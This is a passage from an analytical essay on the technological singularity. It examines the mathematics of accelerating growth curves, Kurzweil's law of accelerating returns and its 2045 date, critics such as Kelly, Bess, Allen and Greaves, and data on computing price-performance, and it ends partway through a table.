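# The technological singularity as a compression of history

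## What the claim says, and which kinds of growth reach a date

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological change becomes so fast that human history as we know it ends. Most writers who expect it argue from a long record of acceleration. The first steps of life took billions of years, the first human techniques (sharp edges, fire, the wheel) took tens of thousands, and by the end of the twentieth century the World Wide Web could spread across the world within a decade. If the intervals keep shrinking, they argue, they will soon approach zero. The idea's best-known proponent, the American inventor and computer scientist Ray Kurzweil, puts the date at 2045. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes the singularity as change so rapid and profound that it represents "a rupture in the fabric of human history".

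The term goes back to the 1950s. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir of the mathematician and computing pioneer, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about how technology kept advancing faster. It seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not carry on in its familiar form. This is Ulam's paraphrase, though later writers, including Kurzweil, usually quote it as von Neumann's words. It is therefore unclear who said what, how seriously, and whether either man had a particular curve in mind. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, took up the term in a 1986 novel and in a 1993 essay, where he tied it to the arrival of minds greater than human ones.

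The term has since gathered more meanings. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine in the literature and found three main groups: accelerating change, a limit to prediction, and the "intelligence explosion", the mathematician I. J. Good's term for machines designing better machines in an accelerating loop. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, argued that all careful accounts include acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Whether acceleration alone leads to a discontinuity depends largely on the growth curve, and each curve gives a definite answer.

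### What it could mean for time to collapse

People who say that history is being compressed may mean that more major events happen each year, a claim that requires a list of events to count. They may also mean that a fixed amount of change takes less time than it used to, which requires a way to measure change. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, measured it in years of progress "at the rate in 2000". He estimated that humanity would make twenty such years of progress in the fourteen years to 2014, and another twenty in the seven years after that.

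These would be a single claim if all events were the same size, since four events per century is one event every twenty-five years. But events differ in size, and a list that includes smaller and smaller events as it nears the present will have more of them per year even if the underlying pace of change is constant.

A third meaning is that the period over which anyone can make useful predictions gets shorter. Vinge (1993) said in *What is the Singularity?* that present models of reality are not good enough to predict anything past the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Kurzweil thinks people can still say meaningful things about what comes after that.

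Faster change can reduce how many years ahead people can foresee. Suppose they can see ahead only through a fixed amount of change, such as the twenty years' worth in Kurzweil's example. Doubling the pace of change then roughly halves the number of calendar years they can foresee. But acceleration and loss of foresight are only loosely linked, and foresight can also fail without any acceleration. Sandberg describes a model by Hamacher in which supply and demand repeatedly reset the price of a product. For some settings the price series is chaotic, so a small initial error grows exponentially until the forecast is worthless, even if the modelled economy isn't growing.

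Sandberg also discusses a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from a very low level. People are poor at noticing differences far below the human level, so they see little happening until machines cross the narrow human range, which looks like a leap. Their surprise therefore does not prove that progress is accelerating. Acceleration also does not by itself determine how far ahead people can see.

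### Five curves

If x is the quantity that is growing, dx/dt is its growth per year. Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so dx/dt = k. Exponential growth multiplies x by the same factor over equal spans of time, so dx/dt = kx. The solution is x = x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting value, and the doubling time is always about 0.69/k.

In double exponential growth, the doubling time itself shrinks exponentially. For example, starting from x = 1 at t = 0, dx/dt = k(1 + ln x)x gives x = exp(e^(kt) − 1). Hyperbolic growth has the form x = C/(T − t) and becomes infinite at the date T. It solves dx/dt = kx², with C = 1/k. Logistic growth, the S-curve, follows dx/dt = r(K − x)x. It looks exponential while x is small, then slows and levels off at the ceiling K.

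The table starts all five at 1 and gives each the same initial growth, one per cent a year.

| Growth | x after t years | Year 50 | Year 99 | Year 100 | Year 200 | Year 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + 0.01t | 1.5 | 1.99 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Exponential | e^(0.01t) | 1.65 | 2.69 | 2.72 | 7.39 | 148 |
| Double exponential | exp(e^(0.01t) − 1) | 1.91 | 5.43 | 5.57 | 595 | about 10⁶⁴ |
| Hyperbolic | 100/(100 − t) | 2 | 100 | infinite | no value | no value |
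| Logistic, ceiling 10 | 10/(1 + 9e^(−t/90)) | 1.62 | 2.50 | 2.52 | 5.06 | 9.66 |

In the column for year 50, halfway to the hyperbola's date, the hyperbola stands at 2 and the double exponential at 1.91, while the exponential and the logistic differ by less than two per cent. With rough historical data, nobody could tell the curves in either pair apart. That should worry anyone who extrapolates, because the curves later diverge. The hyperbola reaches infinity at year 100 and the double exponential never does, while the logistic levels off and the exponential keeps growing.

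Why does dx/dt = kx never arrive at infinity? Each doubling takes the same time as the last. Infinity lies an endless number of doublings away, so it takes an endless time to get there. With dx/dt = kx² each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Going from x₀ to 2x₀ takes 1/(2kx₀) years, going from 2x₀ to 4x₀ takes 1/(4kx₀), and so on, and the endless list of times adds up to a finite total:

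T = 1/(kx₀)

In the table, k is 0.01 and x₀ is 1, so the date is year 100. If x₀ were 2, the quantity would become infinite at year 50.

Growth reaches infinity at a finite date for any exponent above 1, not just 2. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who worked out equations for Vinge's idea, was surprised that an exponent of 2 gave a singularity at all, and then found that a much smaller exponent also gives one. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) solves dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n) from a start of 1. The solution, x = (n/(n − t))ⁿ, becomes infinite at t = n. An exponent of 1.1 therefore gives a date ten time units away, and an exponent of 1.01 gives one a hundred units away. An exponent of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, which never becomes infinite at a finite date.

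Moravec had earlier examined the same border in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) by modelling a mechanism. He first assumed that computing power rises exponentially with knowledge, while computers in turn produce the knowledge. He then weakened the first assumption step by step, and the singularity disappeared only when computing power was proportional to knowledge. Sandberg locates the border more precisely. The double exponential equation above has a factor of 1 + ln x, and its solution stays finite at all times. If the logarithm is squared, the solution (with k = 1) becomes exp(tan t), which is infinite at t = π/2.

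A believer can say that very slight increasing returns are enough to produce a date. A sceptic can answer that the date then depends on a quantity nobody can measure well enough, because raising the exponent in Moravec's equation from 1.01 to 1.02 brings the date forward from time 100 to time 50. The sceptic seems to have the better argument when the aim is to name a year, but it is less clear that the objection weakens the broader claim of faster-than-exponential growth.

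Sandberg lists infinite progress as one of nine meanings of the singularity, but remarks that few if any writers find it plausible. He reports that some growth economists choose their equations specifically to exclude it, because they hold that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. He also reports that Kurzweil said something similar in a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, where Kurzweil found it hard to justify an exponent above 1 in theory and tentatively settled on double exponential growth.

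Sandberg thinks the economists go too far. A model can describe the present without holding for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also produces infinities, and physicists take them as a sign of where the theory stops applying. A fitted date is the year in which a hyperbolic curve fitted to past data would become infinite. On this reading, it marks roughly when some other process has to take over. It does not show which process that is, and a slowdown would fit as well as a transformation.

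Physical growth must eventually slow. Nothing travels faster than light, so the space a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually exceeds that. Sandberg allows that knowledge or culture may escape this limit. But if the number of useful facts is finite, knowledge follows an S-curve too, and "singularity" could then mean the steep middle of the curve, the historically brief passage from very little technology to nearly all that is possible.

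### Two kinds of halving

Much of the confusion about the singularity comes from the phrase "the gaps keep halving", which describes two quite different processes.

Suppose that the gap between major events is ten years today and halves every ten years of calendar time. In a century it would be ten years divided by 1,024, or about three and a half days. In two centuries it would be about five minutes. The event rate doubles each decade, which is ordinary exponential growth, so the gap keeps shrinking but does not reach zero on any date, and the sequence of events has no end date.

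Now suppose that each gap is half the one before: 100 years, then 50, then 25, then 12½. The sum is

100 + 50 + 25 + 12½ + … = 200

and the whole endless sequence fits into two centuries. After ten events 199.8 years have gone by, and all the remaining events, infinitely many of them, have to happen in the last ten weeks. At each event the wait until the next one is half the time left before the end, so the event rate is proportional to 1/(T − t), a hyperbola. Halving is not special here. If each gap were nine-tenths of the one before, the sum would come to 1,000 years, and any constant ratio below one gives some end date.

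In the exponential case, the gap between events halves after a fixed number of years, regardless of how many events have happened. In the hyperbolic case, it halves after a fixed number of events, so the halvings come sooner as events crowd together. The difference is easy to miss in a short record. Gaps of 100, 50, 33⅓, 25 and 20 years, each being 100 divided by its place in the list, begin exactly as the other series does, but their sum grows without limit as the list continues, and the number of events rises exponentially.

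Kurzweil's rule, that the rate of progress doubles every decade, belongs with the calendar clock. His illustration, "fourteen years, then seven", obscures this because readers are likely to continue with three and a half. Michael Bess continues the series to fifteen terms in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, an appendix to one of his books. The last term, about 27 years in the future, is an eight-hour period that holds as much change as the whole twentieth century. He offers this to show where exponential trends lead when people apply them to history uncritically.

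But Bess's series converges to a total of 28 years. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, successive blocks of twenty years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years. The first two are close to Kurzweil's 14 and 7. The fifteenth block takes about eleven months and ends some 44 years after the start, so the absurd figure of eight hours comes from Bess's series, not from exponential growth. The exponential forecast is still startling, and Bess's other objection, that real chain reactions run out of fuel or blow themselves apart, applies to it in full.

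Kurzweil's 2001 essay makes a similar mistake easy. He explains the word "singularity" using a hyperbola, in which a constant is divided by a number approaching zero and the result grows without limit. He then defines his own singularity as the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", which is a different curve. Other writers clearly mean the converging series. Sandberg cites an equation by Gerald Hawkins, based on five data points, for the dates of "mindsteps", or basic shifts in human thinking. Each gap between dates is a quarter of the previous one, so the dates converge on 2053.

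### Why an exponential has no knee

Kurzweil often speaks of the "knee of the curve". *The Six Epochs* uses the phrase for the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, places the world of 2005 close to it, and marks it on a chart. The mark is a product of the chart's scale. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, a seven-year chart needs a vertical axis that runs to 128. The line stays near the bottom until about year four, then rises steeply. A seventeen-year chart of the same quantity needs an axis that runs to about 131,000. Year seven, the top of the first chart, is now about a thousandth of the way up, where the line looks flat, and the bend has moved to about year fourteen. Wherever the chart ends, an exponential spends all but its last three doublings in the bottom eighth. Moving along the curve is mathematically the same as stretching the vertical axis, because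 e^(k(t+s)) is e^(kt) multiplied by the constant e^(ks).

In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kevin Kelly objected that if the singularity is the place where the curve goes vertical, it appears at whatever date the observer stops drawing, so an observer in 1800 would have found it in 1800. He reproduced plots by Philip Winston in which a point that looks vertical on one chart falls in the flat part of the next, where the time axis is a decade longer. Kelly concluded that the singularity is a phantom that moves forward in time with us.

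Kelly is right about exponential growth, and Kurzweil has largely conceded the mathematics. Kurzweil had already granted in the 2001 essay that the curve has "no discontinuity, no rupture" and that growth never becomes infinite; the break exists from the viewpoint of unenhanced humans. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed with Kelly that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is not a discrete event. He compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outsider cannot see, where densities are large but not infinite. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* also allowed for a blurred boundary, describing a "soft takeoff" in which the transition takes years and people may dispute when it began and ended.

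Kurzweil's defence is that a smooth curve can still cross a level that matters. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected machines to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three more doublings took the network from 10 million to 80 million, with far larger consequences. This is a fair answer to the objection that nothing happens at any particular point on an exponential. But it means a forecaster has to justify the level as well as the curve. The level comes from outside the curve (from how many people there are to connect, or how much computation a brain performs), and an error in it moves the date however well the curve fits.

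Kelly's objection does not apply to hyperbolic growth, where the date T stays the same however the vertical axis is stretched. He conflates exponential and hyperbolic growth when he writes that an exponential makes a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. It does so only when the time axis is linear. The chart he was attacking plotted the gaps between major events against time before the present, with both scales logarithmic. A line rising at forty-five degrees on that chart means that each gap is proportional to the time remaining before the chart's zero point. That is the hyperbolic pattern, and its end date is "now" because the chart counts time back from now. Kurzweil called it "utterly invalid" to extend such a line towards the present and claimed only that the chart shows acceleration.

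### Growth in steps

The equations so far treat growth as continuous, as if a population or a stock of inventions rose by infinitely small amounts at every instant. People and inventions come in whole numbers, and many processes run in cycles. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, asked how much of the singularity survives when the model moves in steps. Theirs is a model of innovation by combination, in which existing elements join to form new ones. In its simplest version, if M is the number of elements and A the chance that any given combination succeeds, then each step adds A times the number of possible combinations:

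M(next) = M + A(2^M − 1)

As the steps become infinitely short, this turns into a differential equation whose solution becomes infinite at a finite date. If the steps keep a fixed length, growth is still explosive, but M is finite at every later step. Bellina and colleagues conclude that the singularity arises from the continuous approximation and that forecasters should handle it with care.

The hyperbola in the table shows the same effect. Its equation is dx/dt = 0.01x², and it reaches infinity in year 100. If x is instead updated once every ten years, by adding ten years' growth at the current rate, it is only about 6 in year 100. It passes 16,000 in year 150, and by year 200 it has more than a hundred digits. In this version x is always finite and year 100 is not special, but growth still becomes double exponential, with the number of digits roughly doubling at every step.

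The argument depends on the steps having a fixed length. In a further calculation, Bellina and colleagues forecast milestones by letting the model advance from one to the next. Milestones are the events that compilers of timelines count as major developments in the history of life or technology. The model gives waits of about 45, 30 and 20 years, which puts the coming milestones near 2045 and 2065. Since the continuous version goes to infinity around 2058, they take the 2065 forecast as an illustration that the concept of a singularity does not apply to the discrete model.

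In the stepped formula, each wait between events is about two-thirds of the one before, so the waits add up to a finite total and the end date falls shortly after 2100. Stepping from event to event therefore moves the date by about forty-five years but doesn't remove it. The date disappears only if something stops the waits from shrinking, such as the years it takes to train a scientist or build a factory. Whether any wait of that kind has a minimum length is an empirical question, which choosing between smooth and stepped equations can't settle.

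## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil does not expect any minimum wait to hold technology back before the middle of this century. He bases this on the law of accelerating returns, which claims that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially because each stage builds the tools for the next. A timeline can show only that change has sped up so far. Kurzweil offers the law as the cause, and knowing the cause would give him better grounds for extending the trend.

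### Tools, money and S-curves

The essay Kurzweil put online in March 2001 begins with feedback, in which an evolutionary process uses the methods it has already produced to make the next ones. DNA kept a record of earlier biological experiments, so later ones could start from the results. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, and engineers now use existing computers to design new ones. *Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2004) describes a chain in which evolution created humans, who created technology and now use it to create more.

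Kurzweil treats biology and technology as one continuous process, so he counts billions of years of evolution as evidence for a law about computers. This is a large step, because natural selection has no designer who adopts better tools, and two processes can both speed up without sharing a cause.

Kurzweil's next premise is that when a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it. He says this adds a second level of exponential growth, which makes the whole process double exponential.

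Kurzweil grants that no single method improves forever. Each method, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve and levels off as it nears its limits. A new method then takes over and starts its own S-curve. He calls this replacement a paradigm shift, and he thinks the series of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth.

Kurzweil (2020), in *15 year anniversary of the book the Singularity Is Near*, explains why the replacement should arrive on time. As a method matures, research money moves to possible successors, and one of them is usually already in use in some niche. Around 1960, engineers could not shrink vacuum tubes any further without losing the vacuum, but transistors already had a strong market in portable radios.

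Kurzweil also anticipates the objection that exponential growth always exhausts its resources, as it did for rabbits in Australia. He answers that an evolutionary process draws on its own accumulated "order" and on the variety of its surroundings, and that both are "relatively unbounded". He accepts that matter and energy limit computation, but he expects that limit to become relevant only in a couple of centuries. By order he means information that fits a purpose, so a simple theory can contain more of it than a complicated one. Nobody has a scale for this kind of order, so the claim that it grows exponentially is hard to test except through proxies such as the price of computing.

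### What the equations assume

Kurzweil put the law into equations twice, in the 2001 essay and in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. V is the power of computers, in calculations per second per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build them. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge grows in proportion to power:

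V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is exponential growth. So the premise that tools build better tools does not, by itself, imply growth faster than exponential.

To get the second level, Kurzweil adds N, the resources that people spend on computation, and assumes that N grows exponentially too. Knowledge now grows in proportion to N times V:

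N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The solution, with A a constant, is a double exponential:

W = A exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

If spending stays constant, the solution reduces to a plain exponential, so the faster-than-exponential growth comes entirely from growth in spending. In 2001, Kurzweil mistakenly wrote the solution as V = Ca(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t) and called it a double exponential. The two exponents multiply to give a single exponent in t², so the growth rate rises linearly instead of exponentially. The 2005 appendix has the correct form.

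A more serious difficulty with N is that spending in the equation rises on a fixed timetable, whatever computers can do, whereas the verbal premise says that people spend more because computers have improved. If spending is proportional to knowledge, which is the simplest way to formalize the verbal premise, then dW/dt is proportional to W², growth is hyperbolic, and knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date.

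Moravec had already analyzed a closely related case in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He let both the power of each computer and the number of computers grow with knowledge, and added a constant for human work. This gives dW/dt = 1 + W², whose solution, W = tan t, becomes infinite at t = π/2.

Kurzweil knew that an exponent above 1 leads to infinite growth, since the 2005 appendix derives this result. He set it aside because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because the data fitted a double exponential. Those may be good reasons, but neither follows from the law itself. The premise about money, as he words it, leads more naturally to the infinite growth he rejects.

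In the appendix, Kurzweil also derives the double exponential from the value of networks. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed that the value of a network of n users is proportional to n². Kurzweil thinks this is too high, because if the internet doubled in size, its value to him would rise but not double. He prefers n log n, which leads to dW/dt = W + W ln W, the double exponential equation of the previous section. Whether growth stays finite therefore depends on whether the value to each user is proportional to log n or n, and Kurzweil bases his choice of log n on an estimate of how much one user would gain.

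The equations also leave out people. In them, knowledge grows only in proportion to computation, even in 1900, when humans did nearly all the designing. The assumption that power is proportional to knowledge may also be less cautious than Kurzweil suggests. He calls it conservative because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. Moravec started from the same idea but backed away from it, noting that much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete and that searching a growing stock of knowledge can take a growing amount of computation.

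### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil bases his most quoted forecast solely on his rule that the rate of progress doubles every decade. He concludes that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the year 2000's rate, and that the first 100 years of that progress will take 25 calendar years.

Kurzweil used the second figure against a Nobel laureate who had said on a panel that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. He agreed that the work would take about a hundred years at the current rate of progress, but concluded that the machines were 25 years away.

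The result depends on how one handles the doubling within each decade. If every decade gets the rate it reaches at its end, the total is

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460

By the same accounting, the first decade contributes 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the first five years of the third another 40, for a total of 100 years of progress in exactly 25. But the rate reaches each decade's closing figure only on the last day of that decade, so if it rises smoothly, both forecasts become more modest.

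| Rate credited to each decade | Years of progress, 2000 to 2100 | Calendar years for the first hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Opening rate | 10,230 | 34 |
| Smooth growth | about 14,800 | 30 |
| Closing rate | 20,460 | 25 |

The same accounting explains a smaller discrepancy. Kurzweil said in 2001 that the twentieth century amounted to about 25 years of progress at the 2000 rate, and he later said 20. Counting each decade at its closing rate gives 20 years, while assuming smooth growth gives about 14. His comparison of the two centuries holds under any of these choices, because ten doublings make the later century 1,024 times as productive as the earlier one in every row of the table.

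A year of progress has no unit, so two people can describe the same machines correctly and still get very different totals for a century. Suppose that the power of a computer doubles every year. Someone who counts doublings finds one each year, so the century from 2000 contains 100 years of progress at the 2000 rate. Someone who counts added calculations per second finds each year's addition twice as large as the last, so the same century contains about 10³⁰ years of progress at the 2000 rate.

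Kurzweil measures the overall rate of technical progress by the rate of paradigm shifts. He does not say how large a change must be to qualify as a paradigm shift, so nobody could count the paradigm shifts of 2000 and check whether 2010 had twice as many. Other measures are needed to judge whether a century's worth of progress arrived by 2025.

Growth in computing can at least be measured. In an interview with ACM Ubiquity (2006), Kurzweil said that information technology doubled its power every year and would multiply it a billionfold in 25 years. Doubling every year for 25 years gives a factor of only about 34 million. A billionfold increase takes about thirty doublings, or one every ten months, so the forecast already includes some of the second level of growth.

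### From computing power to 2045

Kurzweil derives the date 2045 from a calculation about hardware. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the calculation and cites the book's page numbers.

Kurzweil expects that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computation. Each year's new hardware would therefore perform at least 10²⁶ calculations per second. That equals his estimate for all human brains together, at 10¹⁶ for each of ten billion brains.

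Kurzweil does not call this the singularity, because he thinks it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. In *So what is the singularity?*, he dates the singularity to the mid-2040s, when he says a thousand dollars will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. A year's new hardware would then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

The estimate for the brain matters less than one might expect. It was 2 × 10¹⁶ in the 2001 essay and 10¹⁶ in the book, and the 2005 appendix mentions about 10¹⁹ for a simulation that captures the detailed behaviour of every neuron and connection. The appendix also gives a formula that Kurzweil fitted to the computers of the twentieth century, where S is the number of calculations per second that a thousand dollars buys:

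S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Under this formula, a thousandfold error in estimating the brain's computing capacity changes the date when $1,000 buys that much computation by less than nine years. Kurzweil is right that large errors of this kind don't undermine his argument, provided the formula keeps holding.

But the formula reaches 10²⁶ calculations per second for a thousand dollars in about 2049, the year the appendix states, rather than in 2045. For 2045 it gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴, roughly a fortieth of the amount the argument needs. A trillion dollars would then buy about 24 million times the computing power of all human brains, instead of a billion times.

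The book's two price figures are also hard to reconcile with the formula. Going from 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s requires thirty doublings in about thirteen years, or one every five months, while the formula gives a doubling every eight to ten months in that period. Four years is a small error in a forecast of this length, but it shows that 2045 is a rougher estimate than the equations make it appear.

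The factor of a billion is harder to defend. AI Impacts finds it unclear why machines that match all human brains in the early 2030s would not already cause a profound disruption. It suggests that a billion makes more sense as an upper bound, a level by which something drastic should have happened. The choice of factor moves the date by more than a decade, and the law does not determine which factor to use.

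AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil counts the hardware produced in a year when he should count all the hardware in use, though the two are probably close if machines last only a few years. A larger gap in his argument concerns software. Kurzweil agrees that hardware is not enough. He expects the software for human-level intelligence to arrive with the hardware by the end of the 2020s, and to come from the study of the brain, where he says scanner resolution and database size double about every year. But AI Impacts points out that he neither compares the pace of software progress with that of hardware nor measures it in years, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time.

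Kurzweil has kept his predicted dates. According to the publisher's summary of his book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), AI will pass human levels by the end of the 2020s, and people will connect their brains directly to AI by 2045. In an interview about the book, reported in PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, he stands by 2029 as the date for human-level intelligence.

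In *Ray Kurzweil*, a page of his statements from 2022 to 2025, Kurzweil still derives his 2029 date from the price of computing, which he says has improved 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939. That is an average of one doubling about every eighteen months. He now multiplies the hardware gain by separate gains in software, whereas the calculation for 2045 counted only hardware.

Kurzweil's threshold for the singularity has changed more than its date. In 2005, he set it at the point where the machine intelligence created in one year would be a billion times all human intelligence. In Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, he says that people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. In the 2024 book, the figure is a millionfold. The first figure measures something different from the other two, so he has not simply lowered the threshold.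 Still, a thousandfold reduction is ten doublings, or about seven years at the rate his formula gives for the 2040s, so the date should have moved if he derived it from the threshold.

### Whether the next method arrives in time

The argument requires a new method whenever an old one reaches its limit. This is its weakest premise, because a series of S-curves adds up to exponential growth only if new curves come often enough. Suppose that each method improves a technology a thousandfold and then stalls. If a new method comes every twenty years, performance doubles every two years on average. If the waits keep lengthening, from twenty years to thirty to forty-five, growth is slower than exponential, even though a new method always comes eventually. For the double exponential growth that Kurzweil proposes, methods must come at shorter and shorter intervals, or each must bring a larger improvement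 than the last.

Kurzweil's main evidence is computing, where he counts five methods, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, in a record of 49 machines. That gives four successful replacements of one method by another, all in one technology, which people single out because it kept improving.

Kurzweil expected flat circuits to stop shrinking by 2019 and thought it obvious that three-dimensional computing would follow, with carbon nanotubes, optical computing and DNA computing among the candidates. Having several candidates improves the odds that one will work, but it doesn't guarantee that one will be cheap enough to take over when the old method stalls.

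Aviation looks like a counterexample to the law. In a discussion under *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, one commenter pointed out that the speed record for manned aircraft dated from 1976. Another replied that the record-holder, the Blackbird, was built for reconnaissance, which satellites had since taken over. The same commenter added that the supersonic airliner Concorde was uneconomical and that there would be no market for a faster one.

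The reply is fair about the Blackbird, but it supports the law less than it seems to. If defenders can switch from the speed of aircraft to the quality of surveillance, they can nearly always find something that kept improving. A technology can also stop advancing because it has no market. Kurzweil's second premise is that money follows improvement, but in this case it didn't.

Bess raises a further difficulty in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* through a comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, which keeps doubling only until it uses up its uranium or blows it apart. Bess concludes that every real exponential process exhausts or disrupts itself.

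Kurzweil can accept the first ending, since a lump of uranium resembles a single paradigm and he already says that paradigms run out. The second is harder for him to accept because the growth destroys the conditions it needs, and a new paradigm does not help if that growth has wrecked the society that would develop it. Bess has in mind events like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when, he says, the world came very close to nuclear war. Kurzweil compares ethical disputes over technology to stones in a stream, which the water runs around. That may be true of disputes over stem cells, but it does not address Bess's case.

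### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves criticized the law in *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that faster computers running existing software would not bring about a singularity. It would also take much more capable software, they said, and writing it required a scientific understanding of human cognition that researchers had barely begun to acquire.

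Allen and Greaves doubted that understanding of the brain would accelerate. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their main claim, that scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complex theories as they go deeper into a natural system. They called this the complexity brake. A computer has billions of identical transistors, they wrote, while evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for a particular job. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reproduces a passage in which they added that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation among neurons, so it gets harder to understand as people learn more. Wladawsky-Berger (2015) quotes them as saying that brain science would need "a massive acceleration" to meet Kurzweil's date.

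Kurzweil's favourite precedent is the sequencing of the human genome. Critics had calculated that the project would take thousands of years at the speed of the early scanners, but it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. A year before Allen and Greaves, Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) explained why this success might not carry over to the brain. The last tenth of the genome was about as hard to decode as the first, so exponentially better machines finished the job exponentially faster. If each part of the brain is harder to understand than the one before, machines have to improve faster than the difficulty grows.

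Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read the book, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay. He also denied that he wanted to copy a brain neuron by neuron without understanding it. In the passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, he says that researchers need to learn how each type of neuron works and how the brain's functional modules connect, and can then use those methods to design intelligent systems. Kurzweil corrects a misreading here, but he also concedes that the software depends on understanding the brain, so he and Allen disagree only about how fast that understanding grows.

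Kurzweil had made an argument on that point from the size of the genome before his exchange with Allen. He puts the genome at about 800 million bytes, much of it repetition, and says that compression reduces it to 23 million, less than a word processor takes up. He argues that a design this small is within reach of human engineers. But the genome's size is a poor guide to how hard the brain is to understand. Kurzweil himself says that the genome sets up a partly random wiring process and that experience then reshapes the connections, so much of what an adult brain knows is not in the genome. The argument does count against the idea that the brain is too complicated ever to describe, but it doesn't show how quickly researchers will come to understand it.

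Allen and Greaves may have tied the complexity brake too closely to brain science. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three routes to the software in their argument: understanding the brain in detail, finding a way to duplicate brains, and building something equivalent from scratch. Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text, have since brought major progress on the third route without a detailed understanding of the brain. This weakens both the case from brain science against Kurzweil's date and his own account of where the software would come from.

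The brake could apply to any research, including research on computers, and Kurzweil's equations show its effect. His basic model is dW/dt = kW, in which knowledge is equally easy to extend however much of it there is. Suppose instead that difficulty rises slightly with knowledge, so that dW/dt = kW^0.9. The growth rate then keeps falling, as it does with any exponent below 1. If W starts at 1 and initially grows by one per cent a year, it follows (1 + t/1,000)¹⁰. After a century W is 2.59, against 2.72 for the exponential, a difference that would be hard to detect in historical data. After a thousand years it is about 1,000, against 22,000.

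If spending rises exponentially, as Kurzweil assumes, it offsets the slowdown, and knowledge eventually returns to exponential growth even with the lower exponent. That growth is not double exponential, however, and it lasts only while spending keeps rising.

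## Computing power per dollar since 1900

Price-performance, the number of computations per second that a fixed sum of money buys, is the best-measured quantity in Kurzweil's argument. It also allows a direct test of his equations, which require its doubling time to keep shrinking.

### Forty-nine machines

Kurzweil plotted his 49 machines by how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars. The machines range from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. On a logarithmic scale, the points curve upwards. He read off a doubling time of three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by 2001. The formula he fitted to the data gives similar doubling times of 2.8 years, 2.0 years and, for the year 2000, 1.2 years.

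The essay describes the machines only as "famous" and gives no rule for choosing them. Fame may favour different kinds of machine at different dates. An early tabulator is famous because a government used it for a census, and a 1990s personal computer because millions of people bought one. Mass-market machines are much cheaper per calculation. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, calculated that an IBM supercomputer listed at $50 million in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of performance as a Dell personal computer of 2004. That is five doublings between machines two years apart, so a list that moves from institutional machines to mass-market ones can steepen the curve by itself.

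### A larger sample

Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, studied all 253 devices for which he could find basic price and performance data. He measured computing power relative to a person working by hand, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds. Nordhaus confirms that the improvement was enormous, with the cost of computation falling by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. However, he dates it quite differently from Kurzweil, finding a sharp break in the trend around 1944 and very little improvement before then.

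The table gives his rates of decline as doubling times, next to those from Kurzweil's formula for the middle of each period (for the first row, 1920).

| Period | Fall in cost per year, Nordhaus (logarithmic) | Doubling time, Nordhaus | Doubling time, Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century | 3.2 years |
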